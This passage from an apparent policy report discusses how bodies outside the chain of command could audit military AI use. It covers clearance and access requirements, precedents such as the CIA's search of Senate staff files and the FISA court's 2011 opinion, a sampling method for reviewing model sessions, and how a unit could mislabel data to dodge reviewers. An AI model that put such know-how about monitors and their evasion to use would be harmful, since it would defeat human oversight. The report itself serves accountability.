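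With those precautions, the official could reasonably give standing approval for one fingerprint an hour. The official could withdraw it at any time, and the outside body would then know only that the fingerprints had stopped arriving.

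## Review by bodies outside the chain of command

An outside body can't determine from hourly fingerprints of a classified log whether the log contains a forbidden search. To find out, someone has to enter the secure facility and read entries, and the operator normally decides who gets in.

### What an outside reviewer needs

Suppose a reviewer from outside the Pentagon wants to examine the job that profiled 2,000 people in the United States under the label "base security". She needs a clearance and, if the unit has moved the job into a compartment, a place on the access list. The government has to vet her like anyone else, but an official outside the Pentagon could make the final decision on her access, meet a deadline and give reasons in writing.

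A reviewer from outside the chain of command needs direct access to the logs, the use filter's settings and the order for the job, because a unit that chooses which documents to show can leave out the ones that matter. The reviewer also needs enough technical skill to notice when 20 harmless-looking requests from one agent add up to a profile.

The people under review must not be able to remove an outside reviewer or cut her budget. If she finds a breach, she needs the power to compel a correction, or quick access to someone who has that power. She also has to be able to publish some results, such as a yearly count of the sessions she checked, the breaches she found and the breaches the unit corrected. An enemy would learn very little from these figures, and they would give Congress a reason to ask for more.

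### The Senate staff on the CIA's network

In 2009 the Senate Intelligence Committee began investigating how the CIA had detained and interrogated terrorism suspects after the attacks of 2001. The CIA put its records on a special network in a building it leased in northern Virginia rather than sending them to the committee's offices. The committee's staff read more than six million pages there. The network included a separate drive for the staff's own work. Dianne Feinstein, the committee's chair, said in a Senate speech on 11 March 2014 that the CIA had agreed that its computer technicians would be the only agency personnel with access to that drive.

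Feinstein said that in 2010 the CIA had removed about 920 documents, or parts of documents, that the staff could already read. In January 2014 the agency told her that its employees had searched the staff's drive. The employees wanted to know how the staff had obtained draft internal reviews of the detention programme that the CIA had not meant to share. The agency's acting general counsel also sent the Justice Department a report suggesting that the staff had broken the law.

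The CIA's inspector general, David Buckley, investigated and concluded, in findings released on 31 July 2014, that two of the agency's lawyers and three of its computer staff had improperly accessed the drive or caused others to. The report to the Justice Department was based on inaccurate information. The CIA's security office had also run a keyword search through the Senate staff's emails, unaware that the agency's director, John Brennan, had already ordered such reviews to stop. Brennan apologised to the committee's leaders, then appointed a board to consider discipline, and the board recommended none.

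The committee was unusually strong, with subpoena power, its own budget, and members the CIA could not dismiss. But its staff could not keep their notes private from the CIA, which they were investigating, because the agency ran their computers. A military unit that administers a reviewer's computer could similarly see which sessions she opened and prepare its explanation before she asked for one. A fairly inexpensive remedy would be for her to use her own computers inside the secure facility, maintained by technicians who work for her employer.

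The investigation still produced a harsh public summary of about 500 pages in December 2014, after months of negotiation over what to black out. The full report remains classified. The finding about the drive came from a CIA official who had the authority to question the five employees and was willing to report against his own agency.

### What the surveillance court was told

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court is a panel of federal judges that approves surveillance under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. It meets in secret and usually hears only from the government. From 2008 it approved NSA procedures for collecting foreigners' communications under Section 702 of the Act, including some that the agency took directly from the internet's main cables.

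Judge John Bates explained what went wrong in an opinion dated 3 October 2011, which the government declassified in 2013. The court had understood that the NSA was collecting individual messages to, from or about its targets. In May 2011 the government disclosed that the equipment also captured bundles of messages, including messages that might have nothing to do with a target. Some of these messages were between people inside the United States.

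To estimate how many purely domestic communications the NSA was acquiring, its analysts manually reviewed a random sample of 50,440 items from the 13.25 million that the agency had collected this way in six months. Bates concluded from the results that the number was tens of thousands a year. He wrote that this was "the third instance in less than three years" in which the government had disclosed a substantial misrepresentation about a major collection programme. He held that the NSA's rules for handling bundled communications violated FISA and the Fourth Amendment, and gave the government 30 days to fix them or stop. He approved the NSA's stricter rules on 30 November.

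The court had the power that the Senate committee lacked, and it got a correction within two months. But for about three years it had approved collection that it did not know was happening. It learned of the collection from the government, then relied on NSA analysts to measure the NSA's error. The opinion does not establish that anyone lied. Lawyers may have described in good faith a system they did not fully understand, and a court that reads only filings cannot catch that kind of mistake.

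The 2011 correction had the same weakness. One of the new rules barred analysts from searching the cable data for Americans' names, email addresses and other identifiers. In 2016 the government told the court that analysts had been breaking this rule far more often than it had reported. Judge Rosemary Collyer's April 2017 opinion noted that the court had complained of an institutional "lack of candor" at the NSA.

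Since 2015 the court has been able to appoint outside lawyers to argue points that the government might not raise. The Volokh Conspiracy's *A new report on section 702 of FISA* (2026) describes a case in which one made a difference. The lawyer warned that using Section 702 data to vet people entering the country could expose Americans' identities, an objection the government had little reason to make, and the NSA now has to limit what it passes on. The commentary suggests that the limits may be excessive. An outside lawyer still works from the government's description of its systems, though, and could not have discovered the bundles by reading it.

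### Inspectors who work at the plant

Reviewers can work on site every day without depending on the organisation they review. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American civilian reactors, has stationed its own inspectors at nuclear plants since the late 1970s. Its regulations require the plant's owner to give these resident inspectors office space and let them into the plant as readily as it admits regular employees. The owner must also make sure nobody warns the staff that an inspector is coming.

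The Nuclear Regulatory Commission employs the inspectors, decides their promotions and limits how long they stay at one plant. They learn how the plant operates, much as the cleared engineer learns how a unit operates, but the plant's owner cannot fire them or cut their pay. The commission can also clear its own employees to see nuclear secrets, so American law already has a precedent for an outside regulator that grants clearances.

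Inspectors who work on site can still miss a problem, and the regulator may fail to act on one. In March 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a hole the size of a football into the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin steel lining. Resident inspectors had been at the plant for years while the damage developed. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's inspector general later found that the commission had let the plant postpone an inspection, largely to spare its owner the cost of an early shutdown.

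A resident reviewer for military AI would have a desk in the secure facility, a badge that the unit could not deactivate and an employer outside the Pentagon. Her job would be harder than a reactor inspector's in one respect. An inspector who finds corrosion can treat it as a fault, but a reviewer who finds a search of phone records would have to judge whether it had an innocent explanation. Her employer would also be weaker than the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which has the government's authority behind it when it regulates private companies, because it would be checking a part of the government that answers to the president.

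### How many sessions to read

A resident reviewer cannot read everything, so she has to take a sample. Call each conversation with the model, or each task an agent performs, a session. If a share p of sessions contain a breach, n randomly chosen sessions include at least one with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n, as with false log records. To make that probability 95%, she needs

n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

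because ln(0.05) is about −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p. The table assumes that one person reads 60 sessions a day, the pace used earlier for flagged requests. The last column assumes that reviewers recognise only half of the breaches they read, which doubles the work.

| Breaches | Sessions for a 95% chance of finding one | Working days for one reviewer | Sessions if reviewers miss half |
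|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 5 | 598 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 50 | 5,990 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 | 500 | about 60,000 |

Two people could therefore do the work for the last row in about a year if they recognised every breach on sight, which they wouldn't. A session in which a model works out where 2,000 people worship looks alarming, but a reviewer can't tell whether it breaks a limit until she has read the order behind it. A session about 12 phones near an address may break a limit without looking alarming. So giving reviewers the right to obtain orders might raise the detection rate more than hiring more reviewers would.

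Finding no breaches in a sample also doesn't rule out many across the network. If a reviewer reads 2,995 sessions and finds nothing, she can be 95% confident that fewer than one session in 1,000 contains a breach she would recognise. On a network with 50,000 sessions a day, almost 50 a day could still contain one.

The reviewer can find a breach sooner by concentrating on sessions where breaches are likely. Suppose that one session in 10,000 contains a breach, and that 90% of the breaches fall in the 5% of sessions that use data about Americans. Within that 5%, the rate is 18 in 10,000. A sample of about 1,660 of those sessions gives a 95% chance of finding a breach, and one person could read it in 28 working days, compared with 500 for a random sample of the whole log that gives the same chance. This works only if the data is labeled accurately. A unit that knows reviewers concentrate on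 American data has a reason to disguise it under a label such as "regional phone records", so part of the sample should still come from the whole log. The reviewer should also choose the sessions herself, once the log can no longer be changed, and not tell the unit which ones until she opens them.

### Who could do this now

No existing body meets all the requirements. In the table, "secure" means protected from both the Pentagon and the president, because either may want the forbidden use.

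| Body | Secure access to secrets | Direct access to systems | Technical skill | Secure post and budget | Power to compel correction | Public reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon's inspector general | No; the secretary can stop some secret inquiries | Yes, a legal right to records | Some | No | No, recommends | Often |
| GAO | Partly; weakest on intelligence | Partly | Strong in auditing, some in AI | Yes, works for Congress | No, recommends | Yes |
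| Congressional committees | Members need no clearance; staff do | Rarely; they request documents | Limited | Yes | Yes, through legislation and funding | When they choose |
| Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court | Judges need no clearance | No, relies on filings | Limited | Yes, judges serve for life | Yes, within FISA | Some opinions |
| Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board | No | Partly; it requests records | Some | No | No, advises | Yes |
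| Cleared private evaluators | No | Only what a contract grants | Potentially the best | No | No | Only with official release |

Several of these bodies also have gaps in their jurisdiction. The surveillance court would not ordinarily review an Army unit's use of bought location data, because buying the data does not require a FISA order. The oversight board works on counterterrorism, so it could examine the profiles only if the threat to the base involved terrorism. The defense secretary can stop the inspector general from investigating certain matters, such as operational plans and intelligence, though the inspector general must then tell Congress within 30 days.

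GAO comes closest to being independent, and in its 2026 survey it disclosed more about the Pentagon's AI monitoring than the Pentagon had. But GAO cannot sue for records of activities that the president has designated as foreign intelligence, and it cannot order corrections.

### The removals of 2025

The "no" entries for job security in the table partly reflect recent events. On 24 January 2025 President Trump dismissed 17 inspectors general, including the Pentagon's. All but two cabinet agencies lost their inspector general, and each dismissed official received an identical two-sentence email citing "changing priorities", according to AM 920 The Answer's *Federal judge refuses to reinstate eight former inspectors general*.

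The law required Trump to give Congress 30 days' notice and a detailed reason before firing the inspectors general. Eight of them sued, and in September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes ruled that he had violated the law but refused to reinstate them. She reasoned that losing 30 days of work was not irreparable harm, according to Bloomberg Law's *Inspectors General Fired by Trump Denied Order to Resume Work* (2025). The protection therefore amounted to a month's delay, which the court did not enforce. Nothing published since shows that any of the eight have returned to their posts.

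The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board lost most of its members the same month. A district court's *Memorandum Opinion* describes it as an independent, nonpartisan board of experts that reviews counterterrorism programmes for their effect on privacy and civil liberties. Trump pressed its three Democrats to resign, then fired two of them, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten. The third, the chair, was already due to leave. Felten is a computer scientist, so the board also lost rare technical expertise.

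The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board has five seats and needs three members to conduct oversight, according to Nextgov's *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body* (2025). With Republican Beth Williams as its only member, the board could not open or close projects, though The Record reports that staff could continue approved ones. A district court ruled in May 2025 that the firings of two Democratic members were illegal, but an appeals court put that ruling on hold.

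In April 2026 the staff published a largely favourable report on Section 702. According to the Volokh Conspiracy's summary, the FBI followed the newest rules for searching the data for information about Americans 98.5% of the time, and the number of such searches fell from about 57,000 in 2023 to 7,400 in 2025. These results are good if accurate, and they may well be, but civil liberties groups questioned the findings, according to Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026). A full board might have reached the same conclusions, but only one member remains, so readers cannot know what her former colleagues would have challenged.

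The two Democrats' case is still undecided. Their lawyer told a D.C. Circuit panel in November 2026 that Congress had shown it wanted the board to be independent when it moved the board out of the Executive Office of the President and deleted a key clause from its statute (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *Privacy Board Dems Say Congress Blocked Firing By Trump*). James (2026) notes in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog* that the outcome could affect other agencies too.

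Congress's intent may no longer be enough to protect members of these bodies from removal. In its *Slaughter* decision, which concerned a fired member of the Federal Trade Commission, the Supreme Court expanded the president's power to remove executive branch officials, with few exceptions. Within days, the White House cited the ruling when it fired two election commissioners, according to Scripps News' *Trump removes remaining members of the federal Election Assistance Commission*. The board's two fired members can argue that it only gives advice and so doesn't exercise the kind of power a president must control. Even the Nuclear Regulatory Commission is less secure than it was, since Trump removed one of its commissioners, Christopher Hanson, in June 2025.

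A reviewer in the executive branch may have no reliable protection from being fired by the president. Congress could instead give the job to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), whose head the president cannot fire. But Congress can remove the head of GAO, and in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) the Supreme Court held that Congress cannot give executive power to an official it can remove. GAO inspectors could read logs inside a classified facility and publish what they found, but they probably could not order a unit to stop. Congress would have to force compliance by withholding money, or let a court enforce the limits. Separating inspection from enforcement would be slower than having one strong inspector, but harder for a president to undo.

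### Private auditors and the White House accord

Private evaluators might understand the models better than any official. On 29 September 2026 Trump and six companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, signed a voluntary accord that provides for outside auditors. According to the Associated Press, it also covers companies' internal controls and a committee of each company's board.

These auditors' reviews do not appear to cover classified use. The auditor examines the company, and the company cannot admit anyone to a classified network. The government would have to grant the auditor a clearance and a need-to-know, and the reported terms provide for neither. An auditor could still usefully ask whether OpenAI's cleared safety researchers report to someone other than the executive who sells to the Pentagon, but could not check what those researchers saw. Palantir, whose software may hold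 part of the evidence, did not sign the accord, which is not legally enforceable.

A contract with the Pentagon would give an evaluator the access it needs, but the Pentagon could decline to renew the contract after an unwelcome report. GAO or a congressional committee could hire the evaluator instead. The evaluator would still need security clearances, but it would not depend on the organisation under review for future work.

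### Bills that expire on 3 January

Congress could give outside reviewers access to military AI by law, and the annual defense authorization act is the usual place to do so. The House passed its version, H.R. 8800, by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July 2026. The Senate committee's version, S. 4784, has not reached the floor, because a vote to begin debate failed in July. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026), committee staff were negotiating a compromise in November, and both bills expire unless Congress finishes by 3 January 2027.

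The Senate text has the more detailed AI provisions on record. It would write the Pentagon's standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law and add detail about what it requires. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), people would have to be able to supervise and stop the systems, which would have to record the data and logic behind target selection. The Pentagon would also keep a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The bill would ban AI from any decision to launch a nuclear weapon.

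An outside reviewer could make good use of those targeting records and that repository. But the bill, as described, gives the main testing job to the Pentagon's own operational test office, whose proposed budget the department cut by two-thirds this year. The bill is also less specific about domestic surveillance than rival Democratic bills, so it would do least to enforce the limit on surveillance, which is the hardest to check.

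The House version may pull the compromise in a different direction. Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, found that the House generally favoured industry, while the Senate added reporting requirements and restricted officials' travel until they met certain objectives. She was assessing the bills as a whole, not their AI sections. The final text was still unsettled at the start of December, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) described lawmakers circulating new language on chip exports for it. Senator Tim Kaine, who sits on the Senate committee, expected the bill to be resolved together with defense spending, according to Defense Daily's *Kaine*. That would tie the AI provisions to a much larger argument about money.

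Separate bills have made less progress. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's Secure and Accountable Military AI Act, introduced on 2 June, would restrict the use of AI in domestic surveillance, nuclear weapons and fully autonomous weapons. MeriTalk reports that it would also require senior Pentagon officials to approve certain "high-consequence actions". There is no public sign that it has advanced since. The notification system in S. 5601, the supplier-reporting bill, grew out of Gillibrand's bill, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026). The HALO Act would extend its restrictions to intelligence and logistics support that the Pentagon gives other agencies, which would help close the loophole in which one agency asks another to run a forbidden search. These bills also expire on 3 January.

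Democrats will hold majorities in both chambers of the Congress that convenes that day, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate by Lau and colleagues' count. Jack Reed, who co-wrote the bill on which the Senate AI text is largely based, is in line to chair the Senate Armed Services Committee. Adam Smith, in line to chair the House Armed Services Committee, has promised to make oversight its top priority and restore its investigations subcommittee. Neither majority is large enough to override a presidential veto without Republican votes, so in the near term subpoenas, hearings and spending bills will be more useful to the new chairs than trying to pass new limits on AI.

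On 20 November, Trump ordered federal contractors to consult his administration about requests from Congress and to withhold communications that it considers privileged. A company that disobeys could lose its contracts and be suspended from future work, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Trump orders federal contractors to check with White House before responding* (2026). Four days earlier, the White House counsel had told agencies to get approval before agreeing to appear before Congress.

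The order matters for AI because a supplier's cleared staff may be the only people outside the government who have seen a breach. It does not forbid a company to answer a congressional committee. But IBTimes UK's *Trump Threatens Federal Contractors With 'Corporate Death Penalty'* (2026) explains that the company must notify the White House even when the information isn't privileged. The administration would therefore learn what the committee was looking for before the committee got its answer. Jessica Tillipman argued that companies could have to choose between losing federal business and being held in contempt of Congress for defying a valid subpoena.

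The administration says the order protects confidential information and prevents duplicate legal disputes. Presidents of both parties have claimed executive privilege, which protects the confidentiality of White House deliberations. A log of an analyst's searches doesn't look much like a White House deliberation, so a claim of privilege over it might fail. But no court has tested the order, and a supplier with several hundred million dollars in Pentagon contracts may not want to be the first to challenge it.

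### Leaks and delay

A few dozen outside reviewers would barely increase the number of people who could leak secrets. About four million Americans held or were eligible for security clearances in 2019. Several of the largest recent leaks came from people in operational or technical jobs, such as Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, and Jack Teixeira, an Air National Guard computer technician. Oversight staff can also pose a risk. James Wolfe, the Senate Intelligence Committee's director of security, pleaded guilty in 2018 to lying to the FBI about his contacts with reporters, though prosecutors did not charge him with leaking classified information.

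A better version of the objection is that a reviewer who reads sessions from 30 compartments learns something about all of them, while an analyst may know the secrets of only one. That would make the reviewer an excellent target for a foreign spy. To reduce the risk, the inspectorate could assign different reviewers to different compartments and show them only the sampled sessions. Reviewers could work inside the facility and take out only totals. Security staff could log what the reviewers open, provided that those staff don't answer to the unit under review. Otherwise, the CIA's search of the Senate drive could happen again. Some risk would remain, and for a handful of programmes it might be reasonable to admit only one or two reviewers.

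Delay is a weaker objection, because most reviews would take place after the event. An officer planning a rescue would not have to wait for a reviewer who reads a sample of sessions a month later. Units would lose some time answering questions. If reviewers read 3,000 sessions a month and asked about one in every hundred, units would answer 30 inquiries. At two hours each, that is 60 hours of staff work a month across the network.

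Reviewers with the power to compel correction could do more harm if they used it badly in the middle of an operation, but their orders don't have to take effect at once. Judge Bates found the NSA's handling of Americans' messages unconstitutional but gave the agency 30 days to fix it.
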